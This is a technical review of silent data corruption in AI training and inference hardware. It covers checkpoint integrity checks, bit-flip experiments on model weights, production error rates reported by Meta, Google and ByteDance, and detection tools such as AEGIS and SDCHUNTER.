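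The CRC covers the bytes as PyTorch receives them, so it doesn't detect errors that occurred earlier. *SCOUT* (2026), which describes a system for locating faulty machines during training, notes that checksums in general can confirm that the stored bytes match the captured ones, but not that the captured numbers were correct. A GPU that computes wrongly can therefore produce a checkpoint whose checksums are all valid.

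The operating system then sends the file to a drive, and many drives can accept a checksum with each block and verify it on arrival. Drives have had this feature for more than a decade, but Linux still supports it incompletely, according to *Advancing Data Integrity in Linux* (Gupta, Hellwig and colleagues, 2026). The paper's redesign gives XFS, one of the main Linux file systems, its first checksums for file contents. Btrfs, another Linux file system, already had them.

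Another weakness of file-system checksums is that they reveal corruption only when a program reads the file. The Linux kernel's *Data Integrity* page notes that this may be months after the write, when the original data is probably gone. An operator may therefore discover that a checkpoint is damaged only when a crashed job needs it. The job could still restart from an older checkpoint, but it would have to repeat the training since then.

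Checkpoints also move between storage systems. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes ByteCheckpoint, which keeps new checkpoints on flash drives and later moves them to hard disks. Engineers also usually convert a model's weights before putting it into service. *Plumbline* (2026), a set of tests for training software, counts several conversions between the original checkpoint and the program that serves the model. Each conversion changes the bytes, so the old file's checksum no longer applies to the new one.

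*Plumbline* trains the model for one step at a learning rate of zero, which should leave every weight unchanged, and then exports it. The exported weights must exactly equal the originals. A second test runs the same serving program on the exported and original weights and compares the results. The tests target software bugs, but they should also expose weights damaged in storage.

Loading is the last chance to catch an error in a saved file, and common formats differ in the error checks they provide. A checksum in a PyTorch file catches corruption only if the loading program recomputes it. Users can test their setup by changing one byte of a saved tensor and seeing whether loading fails.

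Hugging Face designed Safetensors, a popular format for sharing weights, so that opening a file can't run malicious code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. The file begins with the length of the header, followed by the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest is raw numbers. The documented layout has no checksum field. A loader can use the header to detect that a file is too short, although Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the library at the time did not sufficiently check the header against the size of the data. A flipped bit in the raw numbers changes neither the header nor the file's length, and every 16-bit pattern is a valid BF16 value, so a file of BF16 weights loads normally with a wrong weight.

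People often use the GGUF file format to run models on their own computers. By default, Aspose's loader does not check the shape and data of each tensor in a GGUF file, according to the company's *CheckTensors* page. Turning on this check adds 10 to 30 seconds for a model with seven billion weights, and Aspose advises against using it in production. Without a stored checksum for comparison, even this check could miss a weight that has changed to another plausible value.

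Operators can add their own protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes an optional feature that makes a file read-only and builds a tree of hashes over its contents, so that any later read of corrupted data fails. This works well for finished weights, which nobody needs to edit, but it can't protect them all the way to the application. *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2023), a tutorial on disk arrays, states that a storage system may not detect errors that arise between it and the application. To catch those errors, the training or serving program has to hash the weights after they arrive and compare the result with a hash computed when they were saved.

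### Experiments with damaged weights

Rojas, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Soft Error Sensitivity of Deep Learning Models and Frameworks*, built a tool that flips bits in checkpoint files at chosen places in the model and moments in training. It works with any framework that saves in HDF5, a common format for scientific data. They tested three models and three frameworks on the Summit supercomputer. Dozens of flips often had little effect on how the models' accuracy improved. According to a summary by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the models were extremely resilient as long as one crucial bit of the floating-point format stayed intact. This is presumably the highest exponent bit, since flipping it can turn 0.5 into about 10³⁸.

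The study corrupted files as a convenient way to imitate silent errors anywhere in the machine, so its results apply less to storage than the method might suggest. Replacing a single 4 KB block with unrelated data would change about 16,000 bits, far more than the dozens that the models tolerated. Further training can also correct a damaged weight, but a model used only for inference gets no further training.

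Designers of flash-based AI hardware have tested inference with far more errors. *Cambricon-LLM* (2024) simulated flash errors in OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, and measured its accuracy on three sets of test questions. Without error correction, accuracy began to drop significantly at a bit error rate of 1 in 100,000, which is more than 500,000 flipped bits even if each weight takes only one byte. At 20 in 100,000, accuracy fell to about 40% of its original level, but a simple correction scheme that protects unusually large weights kept it at 92% to 95%. The scheme failed above 80 in 100,000, when too many small and medium weights had changed. *KVNAND* ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B and found that errors in weights did damage at much lower rates than errors in the model's cache of intermediate results.

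These rates are realistic for raw flash. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, the median error rate before correction was below 1 in 10 million for the older drive models, but about 3 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for the two newer ones. In the worst drive model, 1% of drives had error rates above about 1 in 10,000. The experiments apply to designs that compute inside the flash chip, such as *NVLLM* (2026), which multiplies weights from raw reads and therefore has to check each segment for errors itself. They don't apply to a server that loads weights from an ordinary drive, because the drive corrects nearly all of these errors before returning the data.

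*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) assumes a much higher error rate, with up to 10% of the stored bits wrong. The figure comes from measurements of on-chip memory running at reduced voltage to save power. It may be realistic for that hardware, but the paper applies it to weights in persistent storage, where it is about 800 times the rate of Google's worst flash drives before error correction. The paper also flips only the one-bit weights and not the scale factors that whole matrices share, which limits the damage.

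### Reloading and copying

A bit flip in an inference server's memory disappears when the server reloads its weights, but an error in the stored file returns after every restart and reaches every server that loads the file. The difference is smaller in training, because the next checkpoint saves any weight corrupted in memory unless further training has corrected it by then.

In a large training job, one bad checkpoint read can corrupt every replica of the model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on training two language models, explains that after a restart only one replica fetches the checkpoint from cloud storage and then broadcasts the weights to the others, which avoids overloading the storage service. If the first replica receives a wrong value, all the others get it too, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error because they all agree. Reloading the checkpoint helps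 if the error arose during the transfer, but not if the stored file is wrong. Corruption can also pass to later models, since developers use checkpoints as starting points for new ones, a practice that *A Study of Checkpointing in Large Scale Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes as common.

None of these studies describes a deployed model that gave wrong answers because of a damaged weight file. The closest public case is a forum thread, *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, about a weight file that was only 16 bytes long. The file still parsed as valid but contained no tensors, so anyone who needed those weights would notice. A few bad blocks in an otherwise intact file would be much harder to notice, because the model might only get slightly worse. An operator who fixed the problem by downloading the file again might never learn the cause.

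## Silent errors caught during production training runs

In 2021, engineers at Meta and Google published separate accounts of processors that produced wrong results without any error signal. Meta had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective CPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. In one case Meta describes, a single wrong calculation caused a data-processing job to lose rows.

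AI accelerators also produce silent errors. Counts that several companies have published from their training runs suggest that a job on 10,000 GPUs has a silent error roughly every one to two weeks. The most detailed evidence comes from AEGIS, a ByteDance system that checks calculations during training. Most of the errors it caught had caused no visible problem.

### Counts from Meta and Google

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. The paper counts silent corruption among suspected hardware problems.

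A newer count from Meta is higher. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of these, 37 (5.5%) were in a category that combines silent corruption with other numerical errors, such as "not a number" (NaN) values. All 37 came from seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped above 10 million. The paper doesn't give the cause, but a fault affecting one of a GPU's 32-thread groups would fit this pattern.

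Google's *Gemini* (2023) estimates that silent corruption would affect training "every week or two". The run used several pods of 4,096 chips each, but the paper doesn't give the total.

For its next generations of models, Google automated the search. When a training step produces suspicious metrics, the system immediately repeats the step and compares checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. If a step took ten seconds, that would be one every 19 hours. This is consistent with the earlier estimate, because one faulty chip can corrupt several steps before the system removes it, and the newer run may have used more chips.

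Meta also estimates that about one device in a thousand has silent errors, compared with a historical figure of one in a million for bit flips from particle strikes. By this estimate, the Llama 3 cluster would have contained about 16 faulty GPUs. The estimate has no time period, so it can't be converted into a failure rate.

### How AEGIS detects a wrong calculation

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which looks for errors in two stages. A low-overhead check runs during training and flags suspicious calculations. A second check then confirms or rules out an error in each one, mostly while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data from other GPUs. If AEGIS confirms an error, the operators can remove the GPU and return to an earlier checkpoint.

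The cheap check for matrix multiplication uses a checksum. If 1 stands for a column of ones, multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row, and the row sums of a product AB can be computed in two ways:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The check computes the same sums separately. It adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by this column, which gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty GPU returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 97, and the mismatch would show which row is wrong. The check takes little compute because it multiplies a matrix by a single column instead of by another matrix.

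The two sums never agree exactly because computers round their results. BF16 rounding is coarse enough to hide a real error. But the matrix units of modern GPUs add up products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result to BF16. AEGIS computes its checksum before this last rounding. When Lei and colleagues injected errors about as large as the typical mismatch between the 32-bit sums, this checksum caught nearly all of them. A checksum of the rounded BF16 results caught as many only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

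AEGIS also adjusts the threshold above which it flags a mismatch as suspicious. It raises the threshold, for instance by doubling it, after flagging a mismatch, and gradually lowers it when no more suspicious values appear. To confirm an error, AEGIS repeats the flagged part of the multiplication and compares the results bit by bit.

A similar check covers attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text. Attention multiplies a matrix of values V by a matrix of weights P, and each row of P adds up to 1. During training, the GPU has to compute the gradient of V, written dV, from the gradient of the output, dO:

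dV = PᵀdO

Each row of P sums to 1, so each column of dV must have the same sum as the corresponding column of dO. An earlier error that changes the sum of a row of P also breaks this equality.

Another method, AEGIS, compares results that GPUs already compute twice. To save memory, training programs discard many intermediate results after the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and recompute them in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. The two versions should match in every bit. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint, with one parity bit for each bit position, and compares the fingerprints. It only has to check the end of a chain of calculations, because an error earlier in the chain normally changes the final result too.

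This method runs both computations on the same GPU, so it misses any defect that produces the same wrong result both times. Repeating a flagged multiplication on the same GPU would have the same weakness. Lei and colleagues report that none of the faults they found appeared in every run, but their method is biased towards this finding. *SDCs in the Wild*, which compares results between GPUs, found some devices that failed in every replay.

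### What 35 million GPU-hours revealed

AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training. Only three incidents showed up as training failures, such as a NaN loss. The other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed for some time, if not forever.

Comparing repeated calculations caught 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and related warnings caught the other six, but they had fewer chances to catch errors because AEGIS applied checksums to only a sample of calculations to limit the slowdown. In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. In separate tests with the most complete checksums, the average slowdown was 2.35%.

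To find errors that AEGIS had missed, Lei and colleagues periodically repeated whole training tasks and investigated crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't monitor. The repeated tasks gave matching losses, but this is fairly weak evidence that no other GPU was faulty, because when they trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU with a known fault, the loss diverged only once.

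The group traced that fault to matrix multiplication and repeated the operation 920,000 times. The GPU sometimes returned a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity instead of the correct result, −8.58 × 10²⁰. When the group scaled the inputs up and down, the errors occurred only within certain ranges of values.

All 18 incidents were reproducible on the GPUs that had caused them, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days, so none was a one-off disturbance. Since no one-off disturbances were detected in 35 million GPU-hours, their true rate is probably below about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per GPU-hour, or 86 FIT. This limit can be compared with the strike rates expected from particle beam tests, but it applies only to errors that AEGIS was able to detect.

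Restarting a machine can hide a lasting fault. A diagnostic tool reported a memory fault on one GPU, but the GPU passed every test right after a reboot. A month later, AEGIS caught another silent error on the same GPU, and the tool reported the same memory fault.

AEGIS found no errors from communication between GPUs, as expected if the error checks on the links work. It did catch a software bug that looked like a hardware fault. A program had read invalid data and then written outside its assigned memory.

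### A faulty matrix unit and a flipped bit in memory

Lei and colleagues examined eight faulty machines in more detail. Three had faults in matrix multiplication, three in attention, one in a normalisation step and one in memory.

On one of the machines with a matrix multiplication fault, the group compared the output, a matrix of 768 by 2,048 numbers, with the correct result. The errors repeated at fixed intervals in both directions, mostly in runs of four neighbouring values. The group then added an instruction that recorded which part of the GPU had computed each wrong value, and all of the wrong values came from execution unit 94. The unit's general-purpose vector circuits gave correct results for the same inputs, so the fault was in its matrix circuits.

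The regular pattern presumably reflects how the GPU divides a large multiplication among its units. A simulation that corrupts one random number in the output would not reproduce it. A more realistic one would pick one unit and corrupt some of the values it computes, but only for certain inputs.

The memory fault affected a 32-bit intermediate result that the GPU saved during the forward pass. When the GPU read it back in the backward pass, one bit had flipped. The ECC didn't catch the error, and Lei and colleagues suspect that it had failed. Alternatively, the bit may have flipped before the GPU computed the check bits or after it verified them.

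*SDCs in the Wild* states that ECC-protected memory was not the source of the silent errors it reports. A single flipped bit in a stored number can still get past ECC in practice, but these production runs provide one case of this, compared with seven machines that computed wrongly.

### How often silent errors occur

The Llama 3 run amounted to about 21 million GPU-hours. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so their 678 interruptions correspond to about 57 million GPU-hours if each server has eight GPUs. Dividing the number of events by the GPU-hours gives similar rates for all three datasets:

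| Source | Events | GPU-hours | Events per GPU-hour | Average wait on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 6 | 21 million | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 days |
| Lei and colleagues (AEGIS) | 18 | 35 million | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 37 | 57 million | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 days |

Google's estimate is in the same range. If the Gemini run used two full pods of 4,096 chips, one event per week would be about 7 × 10⁻⁷ events per chip-hour, and one every two weeks would be half that. If the run used more chips, the rate per chip-hour would be lower.

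The differences between these rates may be due to chance. Even if every event were independent, the true rate could be about 1 to 6 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama 3 and 3 to 8 × 10⁻⁷ for AEGIS. The real uncertainty is greater because one faulty GPU can cause several events.

The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the studies counted different things. Llama 3's six events all interrupted training, whereas only three of AEGIS's 18 caused a visible failure. Counting only those three would give AEGIS a rate of about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, a third of Llama 3's. If Llama 3 had the same proportion of invisible errors, it would have had about 36 silent errors in total. This is a rough guess from a small sample, but a count of interruptions could be several times too low. ByteDance screened its GPUs strictly before training, so other clusters may have more faulty devices.

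AEGIS also recorded fewer incidents over time, with 13 in the first half of its deployment and five in the second. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, the average time between incidents would have grown from about six days to 15. Lei and colleagues credit the removal of faulty GPUs. This is plausible, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten even if the underlying rate were constant.

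Like memory errors, these incidents were concentrated in a few devices. With thousands of GPUs, 18 random errors would almost certainly hit 18 different devices, but AEGIS's 18 incidents came from only 13. Errors were even more concentrated in Meta's newer run, where seven servers caused 37 interruptions. A realistic simulation would therefore make a few faulty GPUs fail repeatedly instead of spreading errors across all GPUs.

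### What monitoring misses

Most training teams watch the loss and the gradient norm, and a large hardware error can make either one jump. *SDCs in the Wild* describes ten training runs on one cluster that started from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two. It spiked again in later runs, but at different steps. A bug in the code would normally cause trouble at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected hardware and took the affected machines offline.

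Smaller errors are much harder to detect because the loss fluctuates even without them. In ByteDance's tests, monitoring the loss and the gradient norm identified only 25% of GPUs with confirmed defects. In a separate test with artificially changed values, monitoring the loss detected 16% of the faults and monitoring the gradient norm detected 17%, after an average delay of more than 100 steps.

Even a visible failure can suggest the wrong cause. In another ByteDance case, a GPU filled in a table incorrectly while assigning text to different parts of a model. The program crashed later, in correct code, because two arrays had incompatible sizes. An apparent hardware fault can also come from software. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four investigations of NaN values in large jobs during one month, which traced three cases to infrastructure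 and one to users' code.

Google's replay system quickly separates hardware errors from other problems, but it only repeats steps that already look suspicious, so it would miss an error that doesn't affect the metrics. Most methods that start with a failed or abnormal run have the same limitation.

Wan and colleagues describe one such method, which locates a faulty machine by rerunning the job twice on smaller groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is faulty. The system first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by the remainder when each number is divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups. The method works if there is one faulty machine and its fault appears in both rounds, which is far from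 certain with an intermittent fault. In 19 large jobs, 1.23% of failures required this procedure.

Meta compares servers by running a fixed training task on each and checking whether they all produce identical checkpoints. To make the results repeatable, Salpekar and colleagues had to turn off attention optimisations that normal training uses, so the test could miss faults that only the optimised code triggers. Three of the eight machines that Lei and colleagues examined had faults in FlashAttention, an optimised version of attention.

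Other tools search for defects without waiting for a training problem. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and runs very short tests alongside normal work. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for unusual patterns of software errors on particular processor cores, and Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%. But when ByteDance applied this approach to GPUs, it identified only 17.5% of those with confirmed defects.

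### Why estimates of vendor diagnostics differ

Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics, a set of hardware tests, finds 70% of GPUs with silent errors in ByteDance's production environment. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found that the vendor's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines. *SDCs in the Wild* reports detection rates of 30% for hardware tools and 20% for GPU-Burn, a popular stress test.

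Lei and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to earlier screening. If a cluster has 100 defective GPUs and a test removes 70 of them before training starts, the same test will probably do badly on the remaining 30, because they have already passed it once. Both results can therefore be correct, since the 70% figure is closer to a test's detection rate in an unscreened group, while the figure of two in eight is its detection rate among defective GPUs that earlier screening missed. The sample is also small, and two out of eight is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

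Tests miss intermittent faults partly because they don't run long enough. If a fault appears in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all look normal is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The GPU that failed in one of 50 small training runs had a failure probability of about 2% per run. At that rate, ten runs would miss the fault 82% of the time, and it would take about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The rarest faults in *SDCs in the Wild* produced an error in only about one replay in 100 million. Even a very long test will miss a fault that depends on particular inputs unless the test includes those inputs.

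ByteDance tested its own tool, AEGIS, on eight machines with known silent errors, running a training task ten times on each. AEGIS recognised all eight, but this doesn't show how many unknown faults it misses. *SDCs in the Wild* reports 100% coverage for ByteDance's replay system, but that figure has the same limitation because nobody knows how many defective GPUs were never confirmed.

Diagnostics can also cause problems. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's tool sometimes flagged healthy machines. In one case, it removed a limit the operators had set on the GPUs' clock speed, and training then slowed down.

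### Silent errors in inference

Much less is publicly known about silent errors in systems that answer users' requests. Meta warns that a faulty device could affect thousands of users, but gives no counts. NVIDIA describes the effects of silent errors on large-scale training and inference as "poorly understood" in the abstract of a talk at the engineering conference @Scale.

One reason is that errors are harder to notice during inference than during training. Engineers can follow a training job's loss for weeks, and the GPUs constantly exchange results, so a large error on one of them can disrupt the whole job. An inference server handles many unrelated requests and usually has no correct answers to check its output against. Language models also often choose words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't indicate a fault. A wrong calculation might make an answer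 slightly worse, and the user would probably blame the model.

AEGIS's most productive method wouldn't carry over directly to inference because it relies on calculations that the GPU repeats in the backward pass, which inference doesn't have. Checksums for matrix multiplication would still work, but they would slow inference somewhat. Meta also describes recording the normal range of each neuron's output and looking for deviations. Because the overhead is high, Meta suggests doing this for a sample of requests.

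Finding the faulty machine is also difficult. Meta writes that engineers need detailed measurements from each stage of the system, and that small deviations require much more work than large ones. The cluster can't safely return to service until they have found the source.

If GPUs had silent errors at the same rate in inference as in ByteDance's training runs, a fleet of 10,000 would have one about every eight days. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because silent faults depend on the program and the number format, and inference uses different programs and often different formats. A faulty GPU could also stay in service longer, since it would corrupt only the answers it helped to produce, without disrupting the rest of the fleet.

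## Tests on chips known to compute wrongly

A training team that finds a defective GPU normally removes it, so production records contain only a few of the errors each chip makes. Some researchers have kept such chips for experiments, in which they run the same work on a defective device and a healthy one and compare the results bit by bit. The errors come from a real defect, so the researchers don't have to guess which bits flip or how often, as they would when designing a simulation.

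The two main studies cover 23 GPUs at ByteDance and 15 servers from a cloud provider. In both, the errors depended heavily on the program and its data, and a chip that failed constantly in one task could complete another without error. Most errors did little visible harm to the model, but two training runs on the cloud provider's servers each produced a model that answered every test question wrongly.

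### Why the comparison has to be exact

Two healthy GPUs often get slightly different results when they train the same model, because rounding makes the result of an addition depend on its order. BF16 cannot represent 257, for example, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with thread timing or network layout. In ByteDance's tests, changing the network layout alone altered the training loss, and changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 altered it more than a faulty GPU did.

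Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpGuard* that no single tolerance can separate harmless differences between runs from serious ones. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw output scores but a sign of a serious bug in a normalisation constant. Their debugging tool, which ByteDance uses, reports the first operation at which two runs differ in any bit. Both runs must use the same random seeds, data order and library routines, and the GPUs must combine their results in the same order. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that such settings change the duration of a training step by less than 0.01% and that ByteDance leaves them on in production.

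A mismatch found by exact comparison can still come from software. Zhou and colleagues describe a run on about a thousand GPUs in which a bug made the result of one operation depend on the timing of threads. The bug corrupted a few rows of a gradient, and only for rare patterns of text. Experts searched for five days without finding it. To attribute a mismatch to a chip, researchers have to show that other chips all produce the same result from the same program and inputs, and that only this one differs.

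### The ByteDance GPUs

Of the 23 GPUs in *SDCs in the Wild*, 13 had disrupted training jobs and ten had failed offline tests that ran production workloads.

ByteDance found a quarter of its confirmed defects before the GPU entered service, another quarter in the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment. The paper attributes the defects to ageing and cites the vendor's analysis, which suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. The detection dates are weak evidence of ageing, because a rare defect present from the start could go unnoticed for a year. The error rate typically rose once a GPU had begun to fail, which is better evidence.

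The group recorded the operation in which each GPU's first error appeared. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Operation | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each piece of text to a few parts of the model | 4 |
| Attention | 3 |
| Normalisation (RMSNorm) | 2 |
| Linear layer | 2 |
| Scatter, which writes values to listed positions in a table | 2 |
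| Averaging | 2 |
| Other fused or in-house operations | 4 |

The four GPUs that failed in matrix multiplication then repeated it in different number formats. The test ran the 32-bit and 64-bit formats (FP32 and FP64) on the GPUs' ordinary arithmetic units and the other formats on their matrix units (tensor cores). The other formats included TF32, a shortened version of FP32 for tensor cores, and INT8, the eight-bit integer format.

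| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 and FP16 | TF32 and INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |

Language-model training does most of its multiplications in BF16, and all four GPUs handled that format correctly. A stress test that used only BF16 multiplications would probably have passed them.

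The errors also depended on the input values. The group multiplied matrices on three defective GPUs while varying the size of the numbers. In FP32, two of the GPUs gave wrong results at every size, but the third gave wrong results only in certain ranges. In FP64, one GPU was wrong every time and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong in less than 1% of cases.

The errors also differed greatly in size. On one GPU the average deviation in FP32 stayed below 0.001, and on another it was on the order of 10,000. A deviation as small as 0.001 often disappears in later steps, such as rounding to BF16. BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so a deviation of 0.001 in an FP32 result in that range changes the rounded value only about one time in eight. The number of wrong bits also varied, which fits the simulated stuck-at faults in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*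 (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where single-bit flips made up less than 40% of bit-flip events.

The group compared these GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in hardware exceptions, performance counters, status registers, clock speeds or thermal limits. The number of ECC errors did not correlate with the wrong results. An operator can therefore find such a GPU only by checking its results.

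### How often a defective chip fails

The ByteDance group measured error rates by replaying the workload that had triggered the alert and counting the replays with a wrong result. Some GPUs failed in every replay. The rarest fault appeared in 0.000001% of replays, or one in 100 million. At one replay per second, 100 million replays would take more than three years, so the lowest rates presumably refer to single operations rather than whole training steps.

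The error rate in the AEGIS study is similarly ambiguous. Lei and colleagues repeated a faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and estimate an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Even one failed repetition would give a rate of about 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is probably per output number. Anyone simulating these faults needs to know whether a rate is per number, per operation or per training step, because one multiplication can produce millions of numbers.

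Even a frequent fault can leave some runs clean. ByteDance saw irregular loss spikes in at least six of ten training runs. Rerunning training to find the faulty GPU becomes impractical when faults are rarer. *SDCs in the Wild* estimates that if a fault visibly changes the loss in only one run out of 10,000, finding the GPU this way would use about 2.9 times as much computing as the whole training.

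### Errors in indices

Two of the ByteDance crashes began with wrong integers. In one, a GPU filled in a table incorrectly while assigning text to the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, so the table no longer matched the program's separate count of how many pieces of text each part should receive.

The second crash involved a table with one row for each word in the model's vocabulary. The program divided each word's number by the number of rows and kept the remainder, which is always smaller than the number of rows, so it is a valid position. The defective GPU returned a wrong remainder, and the program tried to read a row that didn't exist.

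In both cases, the error message pointed to correct code. To reproduce these failures, a fault model would have to corrupt the positions and counts that a program uses to find its data, as well as weights, activations and gradients.

### SDCHUNTER

ByteDance built a tool, SDCHUNTER, that finds a defective GPU by replaying the original training job. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The tool returns to a recent checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves, which train on the same data.
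2. Each half computes short fingerprints of the data that pass from one stage of the model to the next. A mismatch narrows the search to a group of GPUs. If the tool can't tell which half is wrong, it runs a third copy on spare machines.
3. Operators remove the suspicious group, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint, usually within an hour.
4. Away from the main job, the tool repeats the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one. It compares all intermediate results and traces the first difference to a single GPU.

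The first two steps need fewer than 100 training steps and slow them by less than 4%. Checking the output of every operation added 684% to the running time in ByteDance's tests, so doing it across the whole cluster would be far slower. Heavy checking also changed the faults on two defective GPUs. The error rate fell and NaN values appeared for the first time, possibly because the checks altered the timing of the calculations.

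SDCHUNTER had found 40 defective GPUs by the time the group submitted the paper. In a test with artificially changed values, it caught 91% of the faults, after three steps on average. The group chose to replay the full model because a smaller one might not trigger the same faults. Results from other tools support this choice. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs that are especially sensitive to errors, did better than GPU-Burn's generic multiplications but found only 37.5% of the defective GPUs.

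### Training models on defective servers

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues from Harvard and Amazon trained whole models on defective hardware. They used 15 servers, each with several AI accelerators, that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests. These tests included a small training run with known correct results. Some of the servers had worked correctly at first and began to fail after use in training. The researchers paired each defective server with a healthy one. All healthy servers produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective server.

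A plain comparison would show where the first error occurred but little about later ones, because one wrong number affects everything computed from it. The group therefore corrected the defective server as it went along. In the first experiment, both servers trained a 16-layer language model, and the group compared their results after every attention block and every feed-forward block (the other main part of each layer). It then overwrote the defective server's numbers with the correct ones before the next block began. For a correct number y and the defective server's version y′, the group calculated two measures:

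mismatch frequency = wrong numbers / all numbers compared

mismatch severity = average of |y′ − y| / |y| over the wrong numbers

Twelve of the 15 servers made errors in this experiment. On the worst one, 2.9% of the numbers from the attention blocks' forward pass were wrong. On the least affected of the twelve, errors occurred only in the backward pass, in fewer than one number in 100 trillion. The highest severity on each server ranged from about 2% of the correct value to almost 10¹³ times that value. The largest figures probably come from numbers that should have been close to zero, since severity is measured relative to the correct value.

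Errors often came in bursts separated by long periods without any. Two servers had especially many errors in their first few training steps, which Ma and colleagues attribute to heavier system load at the start.

The second experiment measured the effect on the gradient, with a 32-layer model of about eight billion weights. This time the group let errors spread within a training step and copied the healthy server's weights to the defective one after each step. If g is the correct gradient and g′ the defective server's version, the relative error is

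‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The largest error on any server was 5.1%. An error of that size can turn the gradient by at most about three degrees. The effect on the weights may be larger, because the optimiser, Adam, rescales each weight's gradient separately, and a single length doesn't show whether the error is spread over billions of weights or concentrated in a few.

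All 15 servers had some gradient error, including the three that had made no errors in the first experiment. One server that had rarely failed before now gave a wrong gradient at every step. Ma and colleagues suggest that the constant comparisons in the first experiment left the accelerators less busy, which made errors rarer. If so, the mismatch frequencies from that experiment are lower than they would be in normal training. ByteDance saw the same effect with its heavy checks.

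In the third experiment, the group stopped correcting the defective servers. Their training loss remained almost identical to that of the healthy server, but the weights drifted apart. One server made no error for 450 steps and then drifted quickly. Most servers drifted at a similar pace even though their error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly triggers the drift, and that training itself increases the difference once the weights differ at all.

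### One mild defect and two ruined models

The group also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B, which means they continued training the existing model on narrower tasks, in this case six sets of multiple-choice questions. Running all six tasks on each of the 15 defective servers made 90 runs. In 28 of them, the fine-tuned model gave exactly the same answers as the one from the healthy server. Another 60 runs produced models with different answers but normal accuracy, between 2.8 percentage points below the healthy server's result and 4.1 above it. The other two runs, both on the same server, ended with an accuracy of zero.

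| Server | Wrong numbers in attention, forward pass | Largest gradient error | Fine-tuning on six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.2% | identical answers on all six |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.4% | zero accuracy on two, normal on four |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1.0% | normal accuracy on all six |
| 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% | normal accuracy on all six |
| 13 | none | 0.4% | identical answers on five, normal accuracy on one |

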